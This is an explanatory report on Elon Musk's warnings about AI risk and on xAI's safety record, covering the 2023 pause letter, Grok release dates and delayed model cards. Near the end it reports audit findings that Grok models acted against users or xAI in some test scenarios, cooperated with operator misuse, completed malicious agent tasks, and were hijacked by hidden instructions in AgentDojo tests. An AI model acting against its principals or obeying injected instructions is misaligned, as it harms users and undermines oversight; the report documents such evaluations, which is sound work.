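# Elon Musk's warnings about AI risk and xAI's safety practice

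## What is xAI, and what has its founder warned about?

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that makes Grok, a chatbot available on its own and inside the social network X. Elon Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, founded it in March 2023 with eleven researchers. By then he had been warning for almost nine years that advanced AI might destroy humanity. He has gone on warning since, while xAI has built one of the world's largest computing centres and released one Grok model after another.

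### The company

SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's business portal, lists 9 March 2023 as the formation date of X.AI Corp. The chief engineer was Igor Babuschkin, formerly of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Musk announced the company in July 2023, and Grok appeared that November, at first for X users on an expensive subscription. Grok is now the name of both the chatbot and the family of language models behind it (programs that learn to write, reason and converse from enormous amounts of text).

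xAI began life with an unusual legal promise. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, it had incorporated as a for-profit benefit corporation, a form that bound it to seek a positive effect on society and the environment as well as a return for its owners. Nevada law required such a company to have an outsider assess its compliance every year, and to publish a report on its public impact. By May 2024 xAI had given up the status, and the yearly report ceased to be a duty.

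In March 2025, xAI merged with X Corp., the owner of the social network X. SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. SpaceX listed its shares in June, renamed its AI division SpaceXAI in July, and completed its purchase of Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, in August. In October the division became SpaceX Super Intelligence, after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. This report uses the name xAI throughout.

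The reshuffling did not weaken Musk's control. He has more than 80% of the voting shares in SpaceX, according to *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, The Economist's article on its July 2026 interview with him. With that share of the vote, he can't easily claim, as the heads of AI companies often do, that boards or investors limit what he can do about safety.

### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It can arise from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can neither correct nor stop it. Loss of control might cause only limited damage, however, and people might also cause a catastrophe using a system that obeys them perfectly.

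These worries are mostly about frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. By that definition, a model stops being a frontier model when better ones arrive. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share listing, uses the phrase to mean "a leading-edge, sophisticated large language model, such as Grok", which makes Grok a frontier model by definition. The difference matters somewhat in practice, because a laboratory that trails its rivals can argue that the leaders' models pose the worst dangers, but a company that has told investors it builds frontier models cannot easily make that argument.

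Disputes over laboratories' conduct often involve two kinds of document, model cards and safety frameworks. A model card, or system card, describes the tests a developer ran on a particular model, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. A card is much less useful if it comes out weeks after the model, because users have already been exposed to the risks it describes. A safety framework is more general and comes before any one model. It sets out which dangers the developer tests for (commonly including help with biological weapons), which results it would consider unacceptable, and what it will do if it finds them.

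xAI has promised to have such a framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it joined other AI companies in a set of voluntary promises, the Seoul commitments. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, and to name the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. If they could not keep a model below those thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it at all. No authority enforces any of this. By the month in which it signed, xAI had already shed the legal duty to report that came with its original status.

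### 2014 to 2018: the demon and the regulators

Musk's warnings go back at least to June 2014, when he told CNBC that he had invested in AI research mainly to keep an eye on a technology that could turn out badly. That August he read *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that surpass human intellect, and wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* dates the nuclear comparison to 2018, when he repeated it without the "potentially" at a festival in Texas.

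Musk became famous as a pessimist about AI for a remark he made in October 2014 at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, reported that he called AI potentially the "biggest existential threat" to mankind. Scripps News' *Elon Musk on AI* quotes the longer passage, in which he compares AI researchers to the man in the story with the pentagram and the holy water, who is sure that he can control the demon but turns out to be wrong. In this comparison, the fault lies in the summoner's confidence much more than in the demon's character. Musk was then an outsider with some investments, so he was warning about other people's work.

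At the same event, he also asked for regulatory oversight at the national and possibly the international level, according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against ‘summoning the demon’ of AI*. Most retellings of the prediction he made there, his most quoted, leave out this demand on governments.

In January 2015 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, which called for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial as well as more capable. Days later he gave the institute $10 million to fund such research, one of the few recorded times he backed a warning with money without acquiring a stake in an AI company. That December he co-founded OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. He left its board in 2018.

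Musk made his most developed case for regulation in July 2017, at a meeting of US state governors. He told them that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation, and a rare case in which government should act before the harm occurred, because by the time regulators reacted it would be too late. He wanted an agency that would first learn what the companies were doing and then write rules. He also argued that companies would not hold back by themselves, because shareholders would ask why a firm was developing AI more slowly than its competitor, so the rules had to bind everyone at once. xAI faced much the same competitive pressure six years later.

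### 2023 to 2025: from "not zero" to one in five

In March 2023, the month of xAI's incorporation, Musk signed the pause letter, which called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Two months later, several hundred experts and executives signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (a laboratory founded by former OpenAI staff) all signed. Musk's name does not appear among the well-known signatories. This is weak evidence about his views, because he had just signed a letter that asked for far more, and in the same month as the statement he told a conference of chief executives that the chance of AI annihilating humanity was small but "not zero".

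In November 2023, at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Musk asked for an independent referee who could observe the leading AI companies and sound the alarm. This was a milder version of his 2017 request, since the referee would not write the rules.

Musk put a number on the risk in March 2024, when he told a technology conference that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of the field, that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. He added that the probable good outcome outweighed the bad one. In March 2025 he gave the same range on the podcast of Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, but this time over five to ten years. IBTimes UK attributes to Hinton an estimate of roughly a 10% chance of extinction over three decades, so the two men could give similar percentages and still disagree about how urgent the risk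 was.

By the summer of 2025, Musk's tone had shifted. Hetzner (2025) reported that, as xAI unveiled Grok 4, Musk said that even if AI ultimately proved bad for humanity, he wanted to be there to see it happen.

### July and August 2026

Musk's fullest recent statement is his interview with The Economist, published on 23 July 2026. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of part of the interview, he said he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. Asked whether humans would still be in control in ten years, he thought it unlikely and compared their position with that of chimpanzees among humans. But he said the most likely outcome was "an age of amazing abundance". He was describing a handover of power that would probably go well, whereas safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean that a system defies its operators' intentions.

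Several outlets, including IBTimes UK, reported that Musk repeated his estimate of 10% to 20%, and the summary above the transcript says the same. In the exchange itself, only the interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, mentions the number, and she does so three times. When she first raised it, he replied that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to look on the bright side. When she asked whether he still held to the figure, he talked about the heat death of the universe. She then asked whether he would board one of his own rockets at such odds, and in the transcript he answers "Yes, but you can't do anything about it." He neither affirmed nor withdrew the number. TMZ's later report, *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026), does not settle whether he still holds the estimate, since it gives Cruz's account of what Musk told him and may reflect nothing newer than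 the podcast.

The larger change was in Musk's view of stopping AI. In 2023 he had asked for a pause. Now he saw no way to halt the momentum of AI and robots, and said that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it, because abundance was the most likely result. But he also told The Economist that AI could move him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day.

Musk nevertheless proposed a system of peer review, described in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The leading companies would hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and each would give its competitors a week or two with a new model before release. Government would step in only if a company had ignored a problem that someone else had flagged, because Musk thought officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge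 whether a model was fit for release. He wanted the arrangement to start immediately and to include Chinese laboratories, with warnings going to both Washington and Beijing. This reversed his 2017 position, which put regulators first because he thought companies could not be expected to restrain themselves.

In August Musk addressed the staff of Cursor for the first time since the purchase. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relays a report by the technology publication The Information that Musk called it inevitable that AI would one day escape human control, and said this was why his company had to build it before others did. Landymore finds this senseless, since an uncontrollable system is uncontrollable whoever builds it. Antena 3's *Elon Musk spune că „umanitatea nu va mai putea controla inteligența artificială*, a Romanian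 report further removed from the source, gives a version that makes more sense, in which the technology to build first is one that would control AI automatically. Neither account includes a full transcript. The argument could still make sense in Landymore's version, because somebody who expects to lose control may still care what aims the system has when that happens, and Musk has long held that an AI that seeks the truth would be safe.

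### Others at xAI

Musk's colleagues have said much less about risk than he has. The exception is Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, who became an adviser to xAI in July 2023. Before he had any role at the company, the center published the Statement on AI Risk under his leadership, the best-known sentence on extinction risk. When the statement appeared, he argued that bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponisation were also urgent, and that societies can manage several risks at once.

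Two co-founders made their clearest statements when they left. Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support safety research, and wrote that such research would become critical as models acted more independently and over longer periods. Jimmy Ba, who left in February 2026, predicted that AI systems would probably begin improving themselves in a continuing loop within twelve months, and that 2026 would likely be the most consequential year for the future of the species. Both were describing the whole field, and neither said how xAI would respond.

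### Predictions, demands and promises

Musk's statements do three different jobs. Some predict what AI will do, some ask other people to act, and some commit his own company.

| Date | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | AI may be the biggest existential threat, and more dangerous than nuclear weapons | Prediction |
| October 2014 | Governments should oversee AI | Demand |
| January 2015 | Researchers should work on keeping AI beneficial | Demand, with $10 million of his own |
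| July 2017 | Governments should regulate before harm occurs | Demand |
| March 2023 | Laboratories should pause for six months | Demand |
| 2023 | xAI, as a benefit corporation, will serve society and report on it every year | Promise, dropped by May 2024 |
| November 2023 | An independent referee should watch the leading companies | Demand |
| 2023 to 2025 | The chance of annihilation is "not zero", later 10% to 20% | Prediction |
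| July 2026 | Humans will probably not be in charge in ten years | Prediction |
| July 2026 | Laboratories should inspect each other's models | Demand that would also bind xAI |
| August 2026 | AI will escape control, so xAI must build it first | Prediction, and an aim for xAI |

Musk's statements rarely include promises. The only clear one in the table was tied to xAI's legal form and lapsed along with it. xAI's other undertakings, such as the Seoul commitments, came from the company and not from Musk's speeches. This may partly reflect what gets reported, because forecasts of doom are more likely to make headlines than pledges about testing procedures. But promises are also rare in the long 2026 interview, where he had every opportunity to say what xAI would do. The peer-review plan comes closest to one. It would have let competitors inspect Grok if they submitted to inspection too, but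 neither The Economist nor Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Musk offered to go first.

A person risks little by making a prediction, especially one with a ten-year horizon, and gives up nothing by demanding government action until governments act. Outsiders can hold a company only to promises about its own conduct.

### Three yardsticks

Musk's own statements are the most demanding standard for judging xAI's conduct. If he believes AI has a one in ten or one in five chance of killing everyone, his company ought to look hard for early signs of loss of control and let outsiders look too. But this standard is imprecise, because he has said different things in different years, mostly about other people, and a critic can always pick the most frightening statement and hold the company to it.

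xAI's written promises are narrower and much easier to check. Either it published a framework by the agreed date or it didn't, and either the framework contains thresholds or it doesn't. Here the weakness lies on the other side, because a company that writes its own rules can write lenient ones and keep them faithfully.

Rival laboratories' practices show what is feasible under the same commercial pressure. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information on vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum. xAI is not a member, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. The members do not show each other unreleased models, so Musk's proposal went further than anything they do. Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices "nearly across the board" among frontier developers. His opinion is informed but not neutral, because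 he had co-founded a nonprofit that presses AI companies to improve their safety practices, and it had just helped to write a letter about the risks of SpaceX's share listing. Comparison with rivals is also limited, since all of them may be doing too little.

These standards can lead to different judgments, because xAI could keep every written promise and match its competitors while still falling far short of what a one-in-five chance of extinction would seem to require.

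None of them objects to xAI merely for existing. Someone can consistently warn about AI and build it if they believe others would build it anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing laboratories will produce a dangerous technology whatever a newcomer does, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20%. A newcomer who develops better safeguards, or gains enough influence to make the others more careful, might lower it to 18%, and could sincerely fear the technology while building it. Anthropic has justified its own existence on roughly these lines. But a newcomer who takes fewer precautions than the rest, or makes everyone hurry, might raise the chance to 22%, and the same fear would then be a reason to stay out.

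So the defence depends on facts about conduct, which the belief that AI is inevitable does not establish. Musk said in July 2026 that the only thing left to try was to make the bad outcome less probable, but he also described an attempt that had backfired. (*Elon Musk on AI* labels these lines as the interviewer's, but the speaker talks of having created OpenAI, so they must be Musk's.) He had set up OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, Anthropic had then split off from it, and the result was to speed up the technology he feared, which "wasn't really my intention". He concluded that all roads seemed to lead to acceleration, and that one could be sad about it or "join the club".

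## Why did Musk sign the 2023 pause letter while founding an AI company?

Most of Musk's demands have been vague about who should do what and by when, but the March 2023 pause letter specified a threshold and a period. Anyone can therefore check whether the company he was then setting up complied.

### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all key actors. If the laboratories couldn't arrange one quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

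The letter asked for less than the word "pause" suggests, and it explicitly ruled out a pause on AI development in general. Laboratories could keep offering and improving their existing products. They could also train new models no more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March. The letter did not define "more powerful", but the institute suggested judging by the amount of computation used in a training run. This has the advantage that a laboratory knows the amount beforehand.

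The letter called on laboratories and independent experts to use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols. Outside experts would audit the protocols, which were to be strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter asked researchers to concentrate on making existing systems more accurate, robust and easier to interpret. It also asked developers to help policymakers set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, establish who is liable when AI causes harm, and fund safety research with public money.

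### The order of events

The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public about a week later. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) gives the same date for the signing by Bengio, the institute's founder, and others. The Future of Life Institute (2023) explained on 31 March that somebody had shared the letter on social media before its embargo ended and that pranksters had added false names, but it said that all the signatures at the top of the list, where Musk's appears fourth, were genuine.

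Musk signed the letter between one and three weeks after he incorporated xAI. The Nevada filing dates the company to 9 March 2023, and the letter's footnotes cite a news report of 16 March, so nobody could have signed the final text before then. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running account of the 2026 trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI, puts the signing shortly before the incorporation, but these dates contradict it.

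| 2023 | Musk's company | The letter and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | The press reports that Musk is approaching researchers about a rival to OpenAI | |
| 9 March | Musk incorporates X.AI Corp. in Nevada | |
| 14 March | | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | | Date printed on the letter |
| 29 March | | The letter is public, with Musk's signature |
| 11 April | The press reports that Musk has bought about 10,000 specialised chips and hired two researchers from DeepMind | |
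| 17 April | Musk describes a planned "TruthGPT" in a television interview | |
| 12 July | Musk launches xAI publicly | Sixteen weeks after the letter's date |
| Early September | Training of the first public Grok begins, going by xAI's later description | |
| 22 September | | Six months end, counted from the letter's date |
| Early November | xAI announces Grok | |

The reports of February and April matter because incorporation alone is weak evidence of a competing laboratory. Some registered companies never hire staff or do anything. Musk was already recruiting before the letter existed. The chips were for Twitter, which he owned, and the April reports described them as meant for a generative AI project.

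Readers could not learn any of this from the letter's list of signatories, which describes Musk as "CEO of SpaceX, Tesla & Twitter". Two other signatories who ran AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, are listed under those companies' names. Musk's entry was unchanged in the version of 5 May, although newspapers had reported xAI's incorporation in mid-April. Perhaps nobody thought to update it, but xAI was the affiliation that readers of this letter would most have wanted to know about.

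### Did xAI break the letter's terms?

The letter's terms covered only the training of models, so they did not rule out incorporating a company, hiring people, buying chips or giving interviews. Just two training runs could have breached them.

After the July launch, xAI trained a prototype called Grok-0, which it compared to Llama 2, a free Meta model much less capable than GPT-4. It then trained Grok-1, the model behind the first public Grok. xAI described that product as the best it could do with two months of training. If that figure is exact, training began in early September, two or three weeks before the six months ran out. So xAI was training models during the period for which Musk had asked laboratories to hold back. Whether this went against the letter depends on whether either model was more powerful than GPT-4.

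They weren't, according to the results xAI published in November 2023. These scores are now only of historical interest, since later models far outperform both systems.

| Test | Grok-1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 62.9% | 92.0% |
| Multiple-choice questions across many subjects (MMLU) | 73.0% | 86.4% |
| Writing short computer programs (HumanEval) | 63.2% | 67.0% |
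| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 23.9% | 42.5% |
| Hungarian school-leaving examination in mathematics, 2023 | 59% | 68% |

Grok-1 came close to GPT-4 only in programming. xAI added the Hungarian exam as a check because the exam was published after the company had gathered its training data, so Grok could not have seen the questions. xAI had an incentive to present its own model favorably, so the true gap was probably at least as large as the table shows. xAI also wrote that the only models to outperform Grok-1, such as GPT-4, had used significantly more data and computing power.

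xAI therefore kept to the wording, at least for the six months. This is a weak defence, because almost every AI company in the world kept to it too, most of them through being unable to build anything better than GPT-4. OpenAI itself may have complied for a while. Sam Altman, its chief executive, criticised the letter in April 2023 for missing most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said in the same remarks that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. If the company that everyone took to be the target could satisfy the letter while disagreeing with it, then compliance says little about anyone's commitment to caution.

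The words "at least" also make it unclear when the pause was meant to end. If it was meant to last until the shared protocols existed, xAI eventually broke the terms, as did every other leading laboratory. The laboratories never agreed on protocols of the kind the signatories described, and they all went on to train models well beyond GPT-4.

The letter's signatories complained that laboratories were "locked in an out-of-control race" and presented the pause as a step back from it. Launching a well-funded competitor sixteen weeks later is hard to reconcile with that purpose. Such a rival can make the leaders hurry, even if it trails them and doesn't advance the most dangerous systems itself. Musk himself now thinks that founding OpenAI sped up AI development.

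xAI's record on the homework was thin as well. It published no safety protocol in those six months, alone or with anyone else. It did take on Hendrycks as a safety adviser in July, and in September Musk attended a closed meeting of technology executives and US senators on how to regulate AI, where he supported having a regulator. That is something, particularly on the part of the letter about working with policymakers. It falls a long way short of what the signatories had in mind for a laboratory.

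### Musk's account under oath

OpenAI's lawyers questioned Musk about the letter in September 2025, during sworn pretrial testimony for his suit accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The transcript became public in February 2026. According to The Indian Express' *‘Grok hasn’t driven anyone to suicide, ChatGPT has’* (2026), Musk testified that he signed because "it seemed like a good idea", and denied signing because he had just incorporated a competitor to OpenAI. He said he had wanted to urge caution, as many others did, and had wanted AI safety to have priority.

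Musk's record gives decent support to the claim that he signed out of concern about AI. He had been asking for restraint since 2014, years before he had a chatbot to sell, and he gave the letter's organisers money in 2015. With that record, he would probably have signed such a letter in 2023 even if he had not been preparing a company. He denied a competitive motive under oath, which makes lying riskier but is a weak check on a statement about one's own motives, since nobody else can observe them. His denial is also compatible with a mixed motive, because he could have wanted caution and also noticed that it would restrain somebody else. The suit did not settle the question, because the jury found that he had filed it too late, according to CNA's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026).

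In the same deposition, Musk compared the two companies' safety records. He said that nobody had committed suicide because of Grok, but that apparently people had because of ChatGPT. He was referring to lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had manipulated users, some of them teenagers, in ways that led to their deaths.

Even if every allegation were true, the comparison would be a poor measure of which product is safer, because far more people use ChatGPT. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) mentions a survey of 260,000 Americans in which 6% paid for ChatGPT and 0.174% paid for Grok, a ratio of about 34 to one. This ratio is a rough guide, since the survey is from 2026 and counts only paying customers. If the two products were equally dangerous to each user, we would expect roughly 34 cases involving ChatGPT for every one involving Grok, and with so few cases overall, Grok could easily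 have none on record. The comparison also has little bearing on the letter, whose signatories worried most about the loss of control of civilisation. A chatbot's effect on vulnerable users is serious, but it provides almost no evidence about that risk.

### The case that the letter served him

A suspicious reading is that Musk signed because a pause would help xAI catch up. If the labs had complied, OpenAI would have had to stop work on any successor to GPT-4. xAI had no model yet, so it could have spent the six months hiring, buying chips and training anything up to GPT-4's level. Grok-1 was still below that level in November 2023, so in hindsight a pause that everyone respected would not have delayed xAI.

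At the trial, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Savitt implied, through hours of questions, that Musk's safety concerns seemed to sharpen whenever someone else was in control. OpenAI was paying Savitt to make Musk look bad, so his opinion carries no independent weight, but the dates and the missing disclosure don't depend on it.

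Musk's defenders can point out that many people who signed stood to gain nothing. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, were not preparing to launch chatbot companies. Three of the listed signatories, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, were research scientists at DeepMind, so the pause they requested would have applied to their own employer. This is good evidence that a disinterested person could support the letter, but much weaker evidence about Musk, who was founding an AI company. The organisers themselves acknowledged that not all the signatories fully agreed with them.

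A better reply is that someone hoping to gain six months on a competitor would not expect an open letter to achieve it, because the letter was unlikely to bind anyone. It was unenforceable, and its fallback, a government moratorium arranged within weeks, was far-fetched. Prominent sceptics said much the same at the time. Bill Gates thought asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who had just left OpenAI's board, called the letter virtue signalling.

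Musk seems to have shared this low opinion of its chances, at least afterwards. He launched xAI in July 2023, with more than two months of the proposed pause still to run. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* recounts that he said at the time that pressing pause didn't "seem realistic" and talked about creating a "third option". At the trial, when Savitt asked him about disclosure, he called the document "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of others had also signed.

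If Musk also expected no delay in March, the theory that he signed to hold OpenAI back is much weaker. His sworn explanation could still be true, because people can urge caution without expecting anyone to listen. He may also have signed to associate himself with caution as he entered the business, a less flattering explanation that is closer to Hoffman's complaint. He would have gained that benefit even if no laboratory stopped.

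His answer in court also doesn't explain his silence about xAI. The letter's being non-binding did not justify leaving out his interest in its subject, and most of the hundreds of other signatories had not just incorporated an AI company. Musk could have announced in March that he was starting a laboratory and that it would observe the pause along with everyone else. xAI was so far from GPT-4 that he would have given up almost nothing by making that promise.

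## How fast has xAI released models, and with what safety documents?

xAI made its first checkable promise about safety documents at Seoul in May 2024, days after giving X's paying users its second language model, Grok-1.5. It has released at least nine more models since. For at least five of those nine, the public got the model before xAI published any safety test results.

### Eleven models in under three years

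The table counts from the day xAI first openly offered a model to the public. A document qualifies as a safety card only if it reports safety test results. xAI published a short technical description of Grok-1 called a "model card", but it contained no such results.

| Model | Release | Days since previous | First safety card | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 3 November 2023 | | None known | |
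| Grok-1.5 | 15 May 2024 | 194 | None known | |
| Grok-2 | 20 August 2024 | 97 | None known | |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 181 | None known | |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 142 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 131 | 17 November 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (reported beta) | 92 | 7 April 2026 | 49 |
| Grok 4.3 | By 27 May 2026 | At most 99 | Unconfirmed | |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | At least 42 | 14 July 2026 | 6 |
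| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 35 | 12 August 2026 (date on the card) | Probably 0, at most 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | 40 | Unconfirmed | |

The first five models came about 154 days apart on average, and the last three about 38 days apart. Releases sped up partly because some updates were smaller. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes Grok 4.6 as an extension of Grok 4.5 with longer supplementary training. But Grok 4.7 came 40 days later with a new, larger base model (the version produced by the first phase of training), according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026).

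At that pace, a model card published 42 days after release, as Grok 4's was, would come out after the model's successor. Releases then slowed. Grok 4.7 was still xAI's latest stable model in late November 2026, and neither Grok 4.8 nor Grok 5 had come out.

### How firm the dates are

xAI released Grok 4 before publishing a system card for it. Eight days after the launch, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the model had no system card. Researchers at rival laboratories, including Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, publicly called the omission irresponsible or reckless. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) links to the Grok 4 card at a web address that contains the date 20 August.

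xAI published a model card for Grok 4.1 on the day of release, but it had been quietly sending some live traffic to the model since 1 November to see whether users preferred it. Some people had therefore been using Grok 4.1 for up to 16 days before they could read about its risks.

The longest delay, for Grok 4.20, is also the least certain, because it relies on reports of a beta (a public test version) on 17 February 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) states that the model was already publicly available through xAI's web and mobile apps, so ordinary users had it before the card came out. xAI could still argue that the count should start later, because Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* dates general availability on Google's cloud service to 14 April, a week after the card.

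Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* lists a preview of the model on 27 May 2026, though xAI may have released it earlier through its own channels.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July, while Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) gives 9 July. The earlier date is better supported, since Axios published its report on the 8th. The model launched without a model card, as Park reported. xAI dated the card's first version 14 July.

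Sources disagree about whether Grok 4.6 was released with a model card. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) confirms the release on 12 August. By the next day, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) described it as the second release in a row without a model card. The card is dated 12 August, and a list of changes dated 17 August includes corrections to four sets of results, so an earlier version must have existed. A web index held a copy at the card's address on 13 August, which suggests but does not prove that the card was public by then.

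Forkast is a weak source for the opposite claim. It calls its contributors "minds", so software may write its articles, and it did not mention that xAI had published a card for Grok 4.5 a month earlier. The Grok 4.6 card most likely came out with the model or within a day of it, and Forkast probably repeated its July complaint without checking.

It is unclear whether Grok 4.7 has a model card. xAI claimed that the model came with its "best-calibrated safeguards to date". Infobae's *SpaceX AI de Elon Musk lanza Grok 4.7 con mejoras en programación* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 blocked 96.7% of harmful requests on HackerBench, a hacking test. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) relays xAI's claim that the model set a record on the same test. Neither article mentions a card. xAI built HackerBench, so outsiders can't judge the record unless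 the company publishes the method and results in detail.

### Were rivals any quicker?

OpenAI and Google have also released important systems before publishing the systems' safety reports. The cases below are all from the first seven months of 2025, when no American law required such reports.

| System | Release | Safety report | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
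| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |

Both companies had explanations. Google called the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, much as xAI called Grok 4.20 a beta. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no card because it was not a frontier model. Companies can abuse this argument, since they decide what counts as the frontier. Anthropic has published its reports more promptly, though it admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests under its own safety rules three days late.

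OpenAI and Google published safety reports late before xAI did, but xAI's delay in 2025 was roughly twice as long as theirs, and it had left more earlier models undocumented than either company. A year later, its six-day delay on Grok 4.5 was shorter than either company's 2025 delay, but by then xAI was subject to a law that had not applied to the 2025 releases.

### From six pages to forty

| Card | Pages | Safety tests by outsiders |
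|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 6 | None mentioned |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 8 | Unnamed evaluators tested an early version; xAI gives no results |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 22, then 28 after a revision | None mentioned |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | More than 40 | Unnamed evaluators tested hacking ability; Scale AI tested refusals on nuclear and radiological weapons |

Most of the added pages advertise what the models can do. The Grok 4.20 card is almost entirely about safety, but SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that its primary purpose is "to detail the capabilities" of the model. The Grok 4.6 card has about 21 pages of results on programming, office work, engineering, AI research and search, followed by 11 pages on safety. The newer cards also have larger charts and more white space, so page counts exaggerate how much the safety sections have grown.

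xAI's early model cards followed the pattern of the Grok 4 card, published in August 2025. xAI reused its test of whether Grok refuses harmful requests, which contains several thousand prompts in six languages. While testing Grok 4.1, the company discovered that it had previously scored only the English prompts, and it disclosed this in the Grok 4.1 card. Across all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the harmful requests in its reasoning mode. xAI deserves credit for admitting the mistake, but people who relied on the Grok 4 card had been misinformed for three months.

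xAI's commentary on Grok 4.1 was also kinder than its numbers. The company wrote that training against sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) had reduced it. But the table beneath gave rates of 19% and 23% for the two versions of Grok 4.1, against 7% for Grok 4. Perhaps xAI was comparing the finished model with an untrained version of itself. A customer deciding whether to upgrade from Grok 4 would want the other comparison.

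The Grok 4.20 model card is the closest to Musk's warnings, because it has a section on loss of control. xAI ran an automated alignment audit, in which software generated detailed scenarios that pressured Grok to misbehave. Grok 4.20 acted against the user in 14% of the relevant scenarios, down from 23% for Grok 4, and against xAI in 4%, down from 12%. But when the operator's instructions encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of scenarios, twice the rate of Grok 4. xAI described this increase as a side effect of making the model better at following instructions.

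The cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 omit the audit, along with two other tests with poor results. AgentHarm measures whether a model carries out plainly malicious tasks such as fraud, and Grok 4.20 did so 30% of the time. AgentDojo measures whether an attacker can hijack a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads, and attackers succeeded in 33% of attempts against Grok 4.20. The figures for Grok 4.1 were no higher than 14% and 5%. Differences in set-up may account for some of the rise. xAI did not print the old figures beside the new ones, and it then dropped both tests just as it began selling Grok mainly as an agent that works through long tasks by itself, which is the kind of use these tests cover.

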